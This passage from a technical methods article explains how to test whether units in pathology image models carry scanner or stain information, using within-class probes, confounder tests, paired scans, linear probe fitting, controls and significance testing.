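| Matching, then a probe | 0.50 | 0.50 | The matched classes cover the relevant biology and no effects cancel |
| Within-class probe | 0.50 | 0.60 | Patches of one class are biologically alike on both scanners |
| Partial confounder test, default statistic | No bias detected | No bias detected | The model of how scanner depends on class is right and no effects cancel |
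| Paired scans, patch by patch | Consistent with no change | At least 20% of patches change, if the scanner is the cause | The two images show the same tissue with the same stain |

Matching can't help with the false pass, since the two sites already have the same share of plasma-rich patches.

### Probing within one class

The most thorough use of within-class probes so far is in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026). Sharma and Tapadiva trained linear classifiers on embeddings from 11 image models to identify which of four "scanners" had produced an image of a white blood cell. They matched the classes by using 79 images of each of five cell types from each scanner. Mean accuracy was 0.997 (chance was 0.25). Classifiers trained on the same embeddings to identify the cell type reached only 0.891 (chance was 0.20).

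They then repeated the scanner test within one cell type at a time. Mean accuracy was 0.990, and even the weakest model scored 0.974. Each repeat used only 316 images, with about 95 in the test set, so an accuracy of 0.990 means roughly one error. With shuffled labels, accuracy fell to 0.25. The classifiers can clearly identify the scanner without relying on differences in the mix of cell types.

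However, "scanner" is too narrow a word for what these classifiers detected. Each of the four is a separate public dataset, with its own laboratory, patients and family of stains. One comes from a CellaVision machine and another from a smartphone attached to an Olympus microscope. Sharma and Tapadiva also split the data by image, because the datasets don't consistently identify patients. Cells from one patient can therefore appear in both the training and the test set, and a classifier may do well partly by recognising blood smears from the training set. The datasets look different enough that accuracy would probably stay high with a split by patient, but 0.990 may be an overestimate.

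These results also describe whole embeddings, which can contain a lot of scanner information even if a particular unit has none. Sharma and Tapadiva estimate that only 3% to 16% of the class-separating part of the embedding, depending on the model, lies in the three main directions that separate the datasets. Some units could therefore follow a cell type and carry little information about the dataset, but their audit doesn't test any such units.

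A within-class probe can still give a false alarm if the class is too broad. Suppose "plasma-rich" means at least ten plasma cells, and plasma-rich patches contain 30 on average at site A but 12 at site B. A unit that counts plasma cells will separate the sites within this class even if the scanner has no effect on it. Narrower classes reduce the problem but leave fewer patches for each probe.

The class label may itself depend on the scanner, particularly if software assigns it. Suppose half the patches from each scanner are plasma-rich, and a unit fires on 80% of plasma-rich patches and 10% of others on both scanners. The software labels every patch correctly on scanner A but mislabels 40% of the plasma-rich patches on scanner B as "other". The unit then fires on 30% of the patches labeled "other" from B ((0.5 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8) / 0.7), compared with 10% of those from A. A scanner probe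 within that class scores 0.60 solely because of the labeling errors. This would not happen if the labels came from gene expression, or from a pathologist who sees each piece of tissue on only one scanner's image and applies the label to both.

### The partial confounder test

Spisak's test starts from the fact that explains the false alarm. If the confounder is associated with the target, a model's predictions can be associated with the confounder even when the model does not use it at all. The right null hypothesis is therefore that the prediction is independent of the confounder given the target. Here the prediction is the unit's activation U, the confounder is the scanner S, and the target is the plasma-cell class C, so the null hypothesis is U ⟂ S | C.

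The test first estimates how likely each scanner is for each class. It then shuffles the scanner labels many times so that they keep this relation to the class but lose any further relation to the unit. With two classes, this means shuffling the labels separately within each class. For the real labels and each shuffled set, the test measures the association between activation and scanner, by default with R² (or a version of it for categories). The p-value is the share of shuffled sets with a value at least as high as the real one.

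In the false-alarm case, with equal numbers of patches from both sites, the squared correlation between firing and scanner is 0.083. Shuffling the labels gives about the same value because scanner A still gets more of the plasma-rich patches, so the test correctly finds no bias.

In the false pass, the squared correlation is zero. No shuffled set can score lower, so the p-value is 1 and the unit passes even though U ⟂ S | C is false. The default statistic causes this error, and Spisak notes that the method allows any statistic chosen in advance. One could instead sum the absolute differences in firing rate between the scanners within each class. This gives 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 for the real labels and close to zero for shuffled ones in a large sample, so the test would detect that the firing rate depends on the scanner within each class.

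The test is harder to trust when the target is a cell count instead of a few classes, because it then needs a model of how the probability of each scanner changes with the count, and a wrong model can give a wrong p-value. Spisak cites a mathematical result that no test of conditional independence can both control false positives and keep useful power for every possible distribution. In simulations with 1,000 independent samples, the test had at least a 94% chance of detecting a confounder that accounted for about 4% of the variance in the predictions. A thousand patches from 20 slides would give much less power, and shuffling them as if they were independent could produce false positives.

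An example from brain imaging shows why the conditional version is useful. Spisak tested models that predict an autism diagnosis from the brain scans of 866 people at several imaging centres. The centre had an R² of only 0.019 with the diagnosis but 0.169 with the predictions, and the test rejected the null hypothesis of no bias (p < 0.0001). COMBAT, a widely used correction for batch effects, reduced the R² with the predictions to 0.05, but the test still detected bias (p = 0.009). Regressing the centre out of the features removed the detectable bias.

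Spisak also describes a full confounder test, whose null hypothesis is that the confounder alone drives the predictions. For a unit, this is U ⟂ C | S. *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?* applies both tests, which have different null hypotheses. The full test would easily reject its null hypothesis for the unit in the false pass, because that unit follows plasma cells on both scanners, though less well on B.

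### Paired scans

Paired scans isolate the scanner without a class label because both images show the same tissue. *SCORPION* (2025) provides 2,400 aligned patches from 480 tissue samples, each scanned on five scanners, and Witte and colleagues' prostate collection contains pairs from two scanners. Carloni and colleagues used the same design with whole specimens, so the grouping by scanner in their plots can't be due to differences between patients.

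The dataset that covers the most conditions is PLISM, which Ochi, Komura and colleagues introduced in *Registered multi-device/staining histology image dataset for domain-agnostic machine learning models* (2024). Each of its 13 slides holds small samples of 46 human tissues and is stained with its own H&E recipe. The researchers scanned every slide on seven scanners, aligned the 91 images and cut a patch from each image at 3,417 matching locations, for a total of 310,947 patches. A separate part of the dataset contains photographs from six smartphones mounted on a microscope.

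PLISM is much better suited to testing scanners than stains. A patch shows the same physical section on every scanner but a different, neighbouring section for each stain, since a section can't take two H&E recipes. The median alignment error between sections is 43 µm, most of the width of the 56 µm patches that Le and colleagues used, so a small cluster of plasma cells could be in the patch for one stain and outside it for the next. PLISM also has only one slide for each recipe, so a probe that predicts the recipe might instead be detecting that one slide is thicker or has a fold.

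This complicates a comparison in *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*. For each PLISM patch, the paper searches 256 candidates from another condition for the closest embedding. For seven foundation models before fine-tuning, that embedding came from the matching location 75% to 98% of the time across scanners, but only 56% to 83% across stains. Stain may well change embeddings more than the scanner does, but some of the gap must come from the different cells in the neighbouring section.

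Two of the recipes also leave the tissue in haematoxylin for about 24 hours. Ochi and colleagues included them as deliberate extremes, and *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* excludes them as unrealistically intense. A stain probe that includes them will probably score higher than it would on slides from ordinary laboratories. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* covers a more realistic range. In that study, 30 British hospital trusts stained neighbouring sections of one muscle tumour, and a single Aperio scanner digitised them all, so the scanner can't explain the considerable differences in colour.

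When one neighbouring section is stained with H&E and the other with IHC, the images also differ because the two stains show different things. *From traditional to deep learning approaches in whole slide image registration* describes HyReCo, a dataset that includes restained slides, for which a laboratory removes the first stain and applies another to the same section. This keeps the cells the same, but the second stain still provides different information about them.

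An analysis of paired scans can miss a scanner effect if it ignores the pairs. An ordinary probe on paired images from the false pass would still score 0.50, because the unit fires on 45% of patches on each scanner. The average change per patch is also zero, because the unit turns off on some plasma-rich patches and on for an equal number of others. The change shows up only in individual pairs or in averages for each class. A second scan of each slide on the same machine would show how much the unit varies without a change of scanner.

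There is some evidence that rescanning changes units tied to named concepts. Zafeiriou and colleagues applied their SAE to 339 prostate biopsies, each scanned on a Leica, a Grundium and a Hamamatsu scanner. Of the SAE's 2,048 units, 69 are named after tissue patterns such as cribriform glands. In tumour areas, these named units accounted for a median of 38% of the total activation on the Leica and Grundium scans, but only 31% on the Hamamatsu scans. The biopsies were the same, so a difference in patients can't explain the drop. But the grading network identified tumour areas separately on each scan, and it may have selected different tissue on the Hamamatsu images. Marking the tumour once and using the same outline on all three scans would show how much of the drop comes from the units themselves.

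## Fitting a linear probe for scanner and stain

A scanner probe can score at chance either because the units carry no scanner information or because the researcher set up the probe in a way that could not detect it. The third premise of the inference, that a probe would find scanner information if it were there, therefore depends on the setup.

Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They trained a separate linear classifier on the activations of each layer of an image model and left the model unchanged. On ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs, a probe on the raw pixels was wrong 99% of the time, and a probe on one of the last layers was wrong 31% of the time. The pixels already contain all the information the later layers use, so a linear probe measures how much information a linear classifier can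 use, which may be much less than the total. Their probes predicted the same classes that the model had learned to predict, but they noted that the method works for any other label, which would include the scanner.

### Choosing the units and the observations

The researcher should write down which units to test, including any sums of units, before looking at the acquisition labels. Otherwise it is easy to pick a unit that appears free of scanner information only by chance. Suppose 20 plasma-cell units all have a true scanner AUROC of 0.60, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.05. If the errors are independent, the lowest of the 20 estimates will be about 0.51 on average. If the researcher reports only that unit, it will seem to carry almost no scanner information.

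If the dictionary is new, it is also best to train it without the test patients. Witte and colleagues trained their SAE only on training and validation patients.

The researcher also has to choose whether each observation, which has one activation per unit and one scanner label, is a patch or a whole slide. This choice should match the later analysis. A hospital that compares plasma cells between patients will probably average over each slide, so it needs a slide-level probe. Software that marks plasma cells on a slide works patch by patch, so it needs a patch-level probe. If both uses are likely, the researcher should run both probes, because they can give very different scores.

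### Splitting by patient

All patches from one patient must be in the same set, either training or test. In most datasets, each patient's tissue was scanned on only one scanner, so a probe that identifies the patient also predicts the scanner correctly.

A linear probe can sometimes identify the patient from a slide's embedding. In *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on slide embeddings from two pathology foundation models, CONCH and TITAN, using patients with more than one slide. The probes identified the correct patient for 14% and 20% of test slides, 45 and 65 times the rate expected by chance. Probes for the hospital reached AUROCs of 0.955 and 0.980. Zhang and colleagues describe a stratified 70/30 split of the slides but not a split by patient, so patient recognition may account for part of the hospital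 scores.

In *AI slipping on tiles*, Bussola, Maggio and colleagues (2019) measured the effect of the split directly. They trained classifiers to tell benign from malignant tissue in images from 82 breast tumour patients and scored them by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than chance. The score was 0.989 when patches were split at random and 0.695 when they were split by patient. For classifying eight tumour subtypes, it fell from 0.945 to 0.561. The split made almost no difference for classifying 11 healthy organs, probably because that task is easy enough to solve without recognising individual patients.

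They also gave each patient a random label, applied it to all of that patient's patches and trained a classifier to predict it. Even with these random labels, the classifier scored 0.354 on the benign-or-malignant dataset when the patches were split at random. When the patches were split by patient, it scored −0.065, about the score expected from guessing.

Leakage of this kind raises scores, so it will rarely make a contaminated unit look clean. But it can weaken the evidence for a near-chance result. Researchers usually support such a result by showing that the same kind of probe can detect the scanner from the whole embedding, and leakage can inflate that probe's score. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for prostate cancer models, measures the gap between within-slide and cross-slide performance. Reporting both scores for a scanner probe would show how much of its success comes from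 recognising slides.

Splitting the data by patient still leaves the same hospitals on both sides. Zhang and colleagues found that the training and test parts of the public dataset WSI-VQA share no patients, yet every hospital in the test part also appears in the training part. The researcher can hold out whole hospitals to test whether the probe recognises a scanner model at a new hospital, but only if several hospitals use each model. Paired scans of a patient's tissue belong on the same side of the split.

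### Fitting and scoring

The activations need a common scale before fitting. For each unit, the researcher calculates the mean m and the standard deviation s over the training observations, then converts every activation u, in the training and test sets alike, to

z = (u − m) / s

Sharma and Tapadiva standardised in this way using only the training set, so the test images did not affect the scale. Standardising each scanner separately would remove the difference that the probe is supposed to detect. If a unit averages 1.0 on scanner A and 1.5 on scanner B, separate standardisation moves both averages to zero. A unit that never fires in the training set has a standard deviation of zero, so the researcher should report it as untestable.

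The probe itself is a logistic regression. For an observation with standardised activations z, it estimates the probability that the image came from scanner B as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·z + b)))

Here w holds one weight per unit and b is a constant. With a single unit, a weight of 0.4 and a constant of 0, an activation one standard deviation above the mean gives p = 0.60. Fitting means choosing w and b to minimise

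loss = −(1/n) Σ cᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + α‖w‖²

The sum runs over the n training observations, and yᵢ is 1 for scanner B and 0 for scanner A. For an image from B, a prediction of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum and a prediction of 0.1 adds about 2.3, so confident mistakes increase the sum much more than confident correct predictions. The factor cᵢ gives the two scanners equal total weight. With 300 observations from A and 100 from B, cᵢ is 0.67 for A and 2 for B. In a patch-level probe, using a similar number of patches from each patient helps keep one large specimen from dominating the fit.

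The last term penalises large weights, and the constant α sets how strongly. Alain and Bengio warn that a probe with too many inputs can overfit, even to random labels, which makes its score meaningless. If α is too large, the weights shrink until every prediction is close to 0.5. Researchers usually try a range of values, such as 0.001 to 10, and keep the one that predicts best in cross-validation among the training patients, again splitting by patient. The loss has no local minima in which the fitting could get stuck, so two researchers with the same data and the same α should get the same probe.

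For a single unit, α does not affect the AUROC as long as the weight keeps its sign, because any positive weight ranks the patches by activation and any negative weight reverses that order. A one-unit AUROC therefore measures how much the activations from the two scanners overlap. Balanced accuracy does depend on the fitted weight and constant, because they determine where the cut-off at p = 0.5 falls.

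The researcher then applies the probe once to the test patients and reports both measures, with a confidence interval. Scanner, stain protocol and laboratory each need their own probe, since a unit can vary with one but not another. With more than two scanners, comparing them in pairs is safest, because pooling can hide an effect. If biology differs between the scanners, the researcher should also repeat the fit within each biological class.

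### From Cohen's d to a probe score

Le and colleagues reported Cohen's d for their cell-type units instead of a probe score. One can convert d into a probe score if the unit's activations are normally distributed on both scanners with the same standard deviation s. If μ_A and μ_B are the mean activations on the two scanners, and μ_B is higher, then d = (μ_B − μ_A) / s.

The AUROC is the probability that a random activation from B exceeds a random activation from A. The difference between the two is also normally distributed, with mean ds and standard deviation √2 × s. The probability that it is above zero is

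AUROC = Φ(ds / (√2 × s)) = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

For balanced accuracy, the best cut-off is halfway between the means, where the two bell curves cross. Each mean lies d/2 standard deviations from the cut-off, so the probe classifies the same share of patches correctly on each scanner:

Best balanced accuracy = Φ(d / 2)

| Cohen's d | AUROC | Best balanced accuracy |
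|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

These three values of d are conventionally called small, medium and large. So even with a large scanner effect, a one-unit probe is wrong about a third of the time, and with a small effect its accuracy is hard to tell from chance.

A small d on single patches can still matter a lot for slides. If the scanner shifts every patch equally and the remaining variation is independent between patches, averaging n patches multiplies d by √n. For example, a unit with a d of 0.2 on single patches has an AUROC of 0.56 on single patches and 0.92 on averages of 100 patches.

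The conversion also shows why even a one-unit probe, which is too simple to memorise patients, needs a split by patient. Consider an example with ten patients per scanner and a unit that the scanner does not affect, where the unit's average varies between patients as much as its activation varies between patches of one patient. The two groups of patients will typically differ by a d of about 0.25 by chance. If the same patients appear in the training and test sets, the probe can use this difference to reach a test AUROC of about 0.57. The difference does not help it classify patches from new patients.

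### Units that rarely fire

An SAE unit is zero on most patches, so its activations are far from normal and the formulas above can mislead. Suppose that scanning the same tissue with scanner B instead of scanner A doubles a unit's firing rate from 2% to 4% of patches, and that its activation is always 1 when it fires. The best patch-level rule predicts B when the unit fires and A when it doesn't. This rule is right for 98% of patches from A and 4% of patches from B, so its balanced accuracy is 0.51. The unit's AUROC is also 0.51.

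No patch-level probe could do much better with such a unit, because the probe cannot distinguish the patches where the unit doesn't fire from one another. If a unit fires on a share f of patches, weighting both scanners equally, its balanced accuracy and AUROC cannot exceed 0.5 + f. In this example f is 3%, so the limit is 0.53, which the unit would reach only if it never fired on patches from scanner A. A patch-level score of 0.51 is therefore almost guaranteed for a unit this sparse.

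The probe is more accurate when it counts firings over a whole slide. With 500 independent patches per slide, the unit fires on average 10 times on a slide from A (standard deviation about 3.1) and 20 times on a slide from B (standard deviation about 4.4). A probe that predicts B for 15 or more firings is right for about 92% of slides from A and 90% of slides from B, which gives a balanced accuracy of about 0.91. The AUROC is about 0.97.

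The researcher should average the unit's activations over each slide and then fit the probe to the averages. For one of their datasets, Bussola and colleagues gave each patient the label that the classifier had predicted for most of the patient's patches. A majority vote like this would fail with such a sparse unit. Even on scanner B the unit is inactive on 96% of patches, so the vote would assign every slide to scanner A and the balanced accuracy would be 0.50.

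Real patches are not independent, because plasma cells gather in clusters and some patients have many more of them than others. If ρ is the correlation between the firings of two patches from one slide, the variance of the slide's firing rate is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent patches. The n patches are then worth only

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. A correlation of just 0.01 reduces 500 patches to about 83, and the balanced accuracy in the example falls from 0.91 to roughly 0.7. With a correlation of 0.05, the 500 patches are worth about 19, and the accuracy is somewhere between 0.60 and 0.65, depending on how the firings cluster. Adding patches does little to help, because n_eff can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 100 in the first case and 20 in the second. The slide-level probe still does better than the patch-level one, but 0.91 is the most optimistic figure.

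### Controls

A low score for the plasma-cell units can only be interpreted by comparing it with the scores of other probes that use the same patients, split and fitting procedure.

The most basic comparison is a scanner probe on the whole embedding. If it also scores at chance, the experiment can't detect the scanner at all, and the researcher can't conclude anything about the units in particular. There may be too few slides, the labels may be wrong, or the two scanners may produce nearly identical images. Probing both the original embedding and the full list of SAE units is worthwhile because the SAE may lose some of the scanner information. There is also little reason to expect the probe on SAE units to be more sensitive. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE-based probes on language models and found no consistent improvement over good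 baselines without SAEs. Simple baselines were also about as good as SAEs at revealing spurious correlations.

A high score on the whole embedding shows that the labels and images contain a detectable scanner difference, but the experiment may still be unable to detect a weak effect in one unit. If 100 independent coordinates each have a d of 0.2, a probe on all of them has an AUROC of 0.92, although each one alone reaches only 0.56. A high score also doesn't mean that the model learned to recognise scanners during training. Alain and Bengio found that passing images of handwritten digits through untrained layers with random weights reduced a probe's error from 8% to 2%.

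Comparing plasma-cell units with random units of similar activity shows whether a low score is specific to plasma cells. For every unit, the researcher calculates how often it fires and how strongly it activates when it does, over all training slides and without using the scanner labels. For each plasma-cell unit, the researcher then draws perhaps 100 other units that are close on both measures and fits the same probe to each. If the plasma-cell unit scores 0.51 and the matched units have a median of 0.51, the result may only reflect sparsity. If the matched units have a median of 0.62, the plasma-cell unit carries less scanner information than is usual for units with similar activity. A probe on five plasma-cell units together should be compared with probes on random sets of five.

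Without the matching, such a comparison is hard to interpret. Witte and colleagues removed the SAE units that their scanner classifier weighted heavily, and compared this with removing the same number at random. They measured the effect with an index that is higher when neighbouring embeddings tend to share a biological label rather than a scanner. Removing the heavily weighted units consistently raised the index, while random removal made little difference until it reached 1,024 of the 3,840 units. The difference is probably real, but some of it may arise because many of the randomly chosen units were almost always inactive, so removing them could hardly change the index.

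A probe can be fitted without the pathology model, using the mean and standard deviation of red, green and blue in each patch. These six numbers are often enough to separate two scanners or two staining protocols. If they predict the scanner well and the plasma-cell unit doesn't, the unit does not reflect a difference that is clear in the images. If the colours predict the scanner but the whole embedding doesn't, the embeddings and labels may be in different orders, which should be checked first. Colour also depends on the tissue, since patches full of nuclei are more purple, so a good colour score is not purely a scanner effect.

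Shuffled labels reveal leaks and programming errors, because no probe should predict them in new patients. The researcher needs to shuffle the labels between whole patients, so that all patches from one patient still share a label, as in Bussola and colleagues' random-label experiment. Shuffling the labels of individual patches would hide a leak, because patches from one patient would often get different labels and recognising the patient would no longer help the probe. With paired scans, the researcher can instead swap the labels A and B at random within each pair of slides.

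Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used a similar control in research on language. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising words. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. In part-of-speech tagging, a linear probe scored 97.2% and a small neural network 97.3%, but on the control task they scored 71.2% and 92.8%. The network's tagging score was therefore much weaker evidence about the language model than the linear probe's, because the network could have memorised most of the answers.

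In a pathology dataset, the control task assigns random labels to patients instead of words. Hewitt and Liang's test sentences shared many words with the training sentences, so memorising labels could raise the probe's test score. With a correct split by patient, no test patient appears in the training set, so the control should score at chance however flexible the probe is. A higher score suggests a leak between the training and test sets.

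*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this kind of control task differs too much from the real task. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, and the best strategy is pure memorisation. The objection is weaker for scanners, because a patient's patches usually all come from the same scanner.

A researcher can also shuffle labels only within groups, as in the partial confounder test. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes a language model's states at successive positions in a chain of reasoning, where early positions succeed more often than late ones. One of its controls shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position. If the scanners handled different mixes of organs, a researcher could likewise shuffle the patients' labels within each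 organ. If the real labels give an AUROC of 0.70, a full shuffle gives 0.50 and a shuffle within organs gives 0.68, most of the probe's success comes from recognising the organ.

Finally, the same units should predict the concept itself, since a unit that is mostly noise would pass any scanner check. The researcher keeps the patients and the split but replaces the scanner label with one for plasma cells. Some units would do poorly. If a unit correlates at 0.21 with a label that divides the patches into equal halves, its d is about 0.43, and its AUROC for plasma cells would be only about 0.62 under the normal assumptions above. Scoring each scanner's slides separately would help catch a unit that follows plasma cells on only one scanner.

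The invented results below show how much these comparisons can change the interpretation of the same AUROC. The plasma-cell unit has a scanner AUROC of 0.51 in all three studies.

| Input and label of the probe | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plasma-cell unit, scanner | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Whole embedding, scanner | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.98 |
| Units of matched activity, scanner (median) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
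| Colour statistics, scanner | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Whole embedding, shuffled scanner labels | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Plasma-cell unit, plasma cells | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.55 |

Only Study 1 suggests that the plasma-cell unit differs from other units. In Study 2, no probe can predict the scanner, so a probe's failure to predict it from this unit does not set the unit apart. In Study 3, the scanner is easy to predict, but the unit barely tracks plasma cells in these slides, and other units that fire as rarely score about the same.

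## What a near-chance score shows

The fourth premise of the inference is that the probe scores at chance. The score is estimated from a limited number of slides, so an accuracy of 0.53 could reflect a true value of 0.50 or 0.60. The researcher also needs to know the chance score, which is not always 0.50.

### Finding the chance level

If 80% of the test slides come from scanner A, a probe that always answers "A" has a plain accuracy of 80%, so chance is 80%. Some studies, such as *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots* with brain recordings, instead simulate a guesser that picks each label at random, as often as it occurs. With an 80/20 mix, that guesser is right 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. Against that baseline, a probe that ignored the units and always answered "A" would appear to be 12 points above chance.

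Plain accuracy can hide a scanner effect even when it is compared with the right baseline. Suppose scanner B raises a normally distributed unit by half a standard deviation, a medium effect. If 80% of the samples come from scanner A and 20% from scanner B, the most accurate rule answers "B" only for extremely high activations, and its accuracy is 0.8002, against a baseline of 0.80. When both scanners are weighted equally, the best rule has a balanced accuracy of 0.60. *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (2019) attributes this problem to classifiers that minimise overall error, and suggests moving the cut-off.

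### Why cross-validation can score below chance

When slides are scarce, researchers often use cross-validation instead of a single test set. They divide the slides into folds and test each fold with a probe trained on the others. The average score can then fall below 0.50 even when the units and the labels are unrelated.

The most extreme case is leave-one-out cross-validation, in which every fold is a single slide. Suppose there are five slides from each of two scanners, A and B, and the units carry no information, so the probe can only predict the more common scanner in its training set. When the test slide comes from A, the training set has four slides from A and five from B, so the probe predicts B. The reverse happens for slides from B, so the probe misclassifies all ten slides.

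Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, simulated leave-one-out with random features and random labels. Logistic regression had a mean AUROC of 0.23, where chance is 0.5. This bias disappeared when every fold had exactly the same mix of classes, or when they removed one training example of the opposite class for each test example. On 49 public datasets, removing examples this way raised the median AUROC from 0.74 to 0.81, so ordinary leave-one-out can make a real signal look weaker than it is. The class weights in the probe's loss should also help, because they make every training set count as balanced.

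Larger folds reduce the bias but don't always remove it. *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles* (2026) predicts traits of readers from their eye movements, then repeats the analysis with shuffled labels. With shuffled labels, the AUROC for native versus non-native readers averaged 0.41 when the folds had unequal mixes of classes and the analysis pooled their predictions. It was 0.49 to 0.51 when the folds were balanced and each had its own AUROC. If a scanner probe averages 0.41 with shuffled labels, a score of 0.50 with the real labels is a sign of scanner information.

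Individual datasets can also score below chance by bad luck. Suppose a unit has the same average on both scanners over all slides, and the researcher splits the slides into two equal halves. If the unit is higher on B in the training half, it must be higher on A in the test half, so the probe learns the wrong direction. Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Classification based hypothesis testing in neuroscience*, link below-chance scores to small samples and small effects. Other datasets score above chance by luck, so the average over many datasets stays at 0.50, but the scores vary more than coin flips would. According to *The Same Analysis Approach* (2017), this is why a simple binomial test on a cross-validated accuracy gives too many significant results both above and below chance.

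### Three claims about the same score

A researcher who reports a score near chance could be making any of these claims:

1. The score is not significantly above chance.
2. The score is significantly below a stated tolerance, such as 0.55.
3. The units carry no scanner information.

"Not significantly above chance" is the weakest finding, because a study with very few slides will nearly always produce it. "Below 0.55" is evidence that any scanner effect this probe can detect is small. No probe score can establish that the units carry no scanner information, since the true score might be 0.501 and a different classifier might do better.

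Published tables often report only the weakest claim, that a score did not differ significantly from chance. For example, *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* tests whether brain features predict recruitment site, before and after correcting for site, and marks results with p ≥ 0.05 as "n.s." A reader can't tell from that label alone how much site information could remain.

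### The probe as a two-sample test

A classifier two-sample test checks whether two groups have the same distribution by testing whether a classifier can separate them. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe five steps: label the examples by group, split them at random into training and test sets, train a classifier, measure its test accuracy, and calculate a p-value. The null hypothesis is that the two distributions are identical. They sometimes write that the test "accepts" this hypothesis, but they explain in a footnote that they mean "fails to reject".

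If the null hypothesis is true and the n test examples are independent and evenly split between the groups, the accuracy is approximately normal with mean 0.5 and variance 1/(4n). With 200 test slides, the standard error is 0.5/√200 = 0.035, and the 95% confidence interval is about ±0.07. A probe that scores 0.53 has an interval from 0.46 to 0.60, which is compatible with no scanner effect and barely compatible with a medium one.

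They also give the test's power, which is the probability that it detects a real difference. If the true accuracy is 0.5 + ε and the test is one-sided at the 5% level,

power = Φ((ε√n − 0.82) / √(0.25 − ε²))

where 0.82 is half of 1.645, the critical value for a 5% test. With 200 slides, the power is 89% for a true accuracy of 0.60 and 41% for 0.55. For a small effect, which gives an accuracy of 0.54, it is only 30%. Most studies of that size would report a small scanner effect as "not significantly above chance".

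Only test slides count towards n. Moving slides from the test set to the training set may improve the probe but makes its score less precise. Lopez-Paz and Oquab describe this as a trade-off, because flexible classifiers find more kinds of difference but need more training data.

Accuracy also discards information, because it records only which side of the cut-off a slide falls on. In simulations with 40 examples and 23 features, *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* (Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues, 2016) found that tests comparing the group means directly detected more differences than tests based on accuracy. This is partly because accuracy on a small test set can take only a few values. With 40 test slides, 26 correct answers give p = 0.040 and 25 give p = 0.077, so a test at the 5% level actually has a false-positive rate of 4%.

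How many extra samples a test based on accuracy needs is less certain. Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016) analysed a linear classifier trained on half of the data and tested on the other half in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*. They found that, up to a constant factor, its power grows at the best possible rate as the data increase. Rosenblatt and colleagues deduce from this analysis that the classifier needs at least 6.3 times as many samples as a direct test. But with many features and a weak signal, the power formulas in the same analysis imply a ratio of about 2.5.

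For a single unit with normally distributed activations, testing accuracy takes about 1.6 times as many test slides as comparing the two means, which also doesn't need a training set. AUROC is a good compromise because, for one unit, it is a rescaled version of a standard rank test, which Rosenblatt and colleagues describe as only about 4% less efficient than comparing means. With 200 slides and a score of exactly 0.50, the 95% interval for balanced accuracy is consistent with a Cohen's d of up to 0.35, and the interval for AUROC is consistent with one of up to 0.29.

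*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) also recommends AUROC for testing several units together, partly because it doesn't require equal group sizes. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) uses the classifier's predicted probabilities, which preserve its confidence in each answer.

### Many patches from few slides

For a patch-level probe, n in these formulas has to be the effective sample size. Suppose a researcher tests a probe on 20,000 patches, 100 from each of 200 slides. Treating the patches as independent gives a 95% interval of ±0.007. But if the probe's successes on any two patches from the same slide have a correlation of 0.5, the 100 patches from a slide count as 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.5) = 1.98 independent ones. The effective sample size is therefore about 400, and the interval is ±0.05, seven times as wide.

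Doubling the number of slides would raise the effective sample size to about 800. In simulations, *Design-Based Inference for the AUC with Complex Survey Data* (2026) found that sampling more clusters, which correspond to slides here, increased the power to detect a difference between two independent AUROCs.

A cluster bootstrap gives a suitable interval without an estimate of the correlation. The researcher draws test patients at random with replacement, separately for each scanner, and keeps all the patches from each patient drawn. The researcher then calculates the score, repeats the process perhaps 2,000 times, and takes the middle 95% of the scores as the interval. The method requires knowing which patient each image came from. Sharma and Tapadiva's blood-cell datasets don't consistently record that, so no one can fully correct the uncertainty in their scanner scores.

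### The permutation test

A permutation test estimates what the probe would score if units and labels were unrelated, using the study's own data. This makes it suitable for cross-validated scores, whose chance level may differ from 0.50. The steps are:

1. Fit the probe with the real scanner labels and record its score T.
2. Shuffle the labels between patients, not between patches.
3. Repeat the entire analysis with the shuffled labels, including the choice of the penalty α, and record the score.
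4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 R times, for example 1,000 times.
5. Calculate p = (1 + the number of shuffled scores that are at least T) / (R + 1).

If 299 of 1,000 shuffled scores are at least as high as the real one, p is 300/1,001, or 0.30. The real score would therefore be unremarkable if the units carried no scanner information. They may still carry some, because a study with too few patients will usually give a high p-value whatever the units contain.

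*Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026), which probes language models, follows step 3 strictly and selects the penalty again for every shuffle. A faster version keeps the trained probe's predictions and shuffles only the test labels. This tests whether those predictions are related to the scanner, but doesn't account for how much the probe would vary with different training data.

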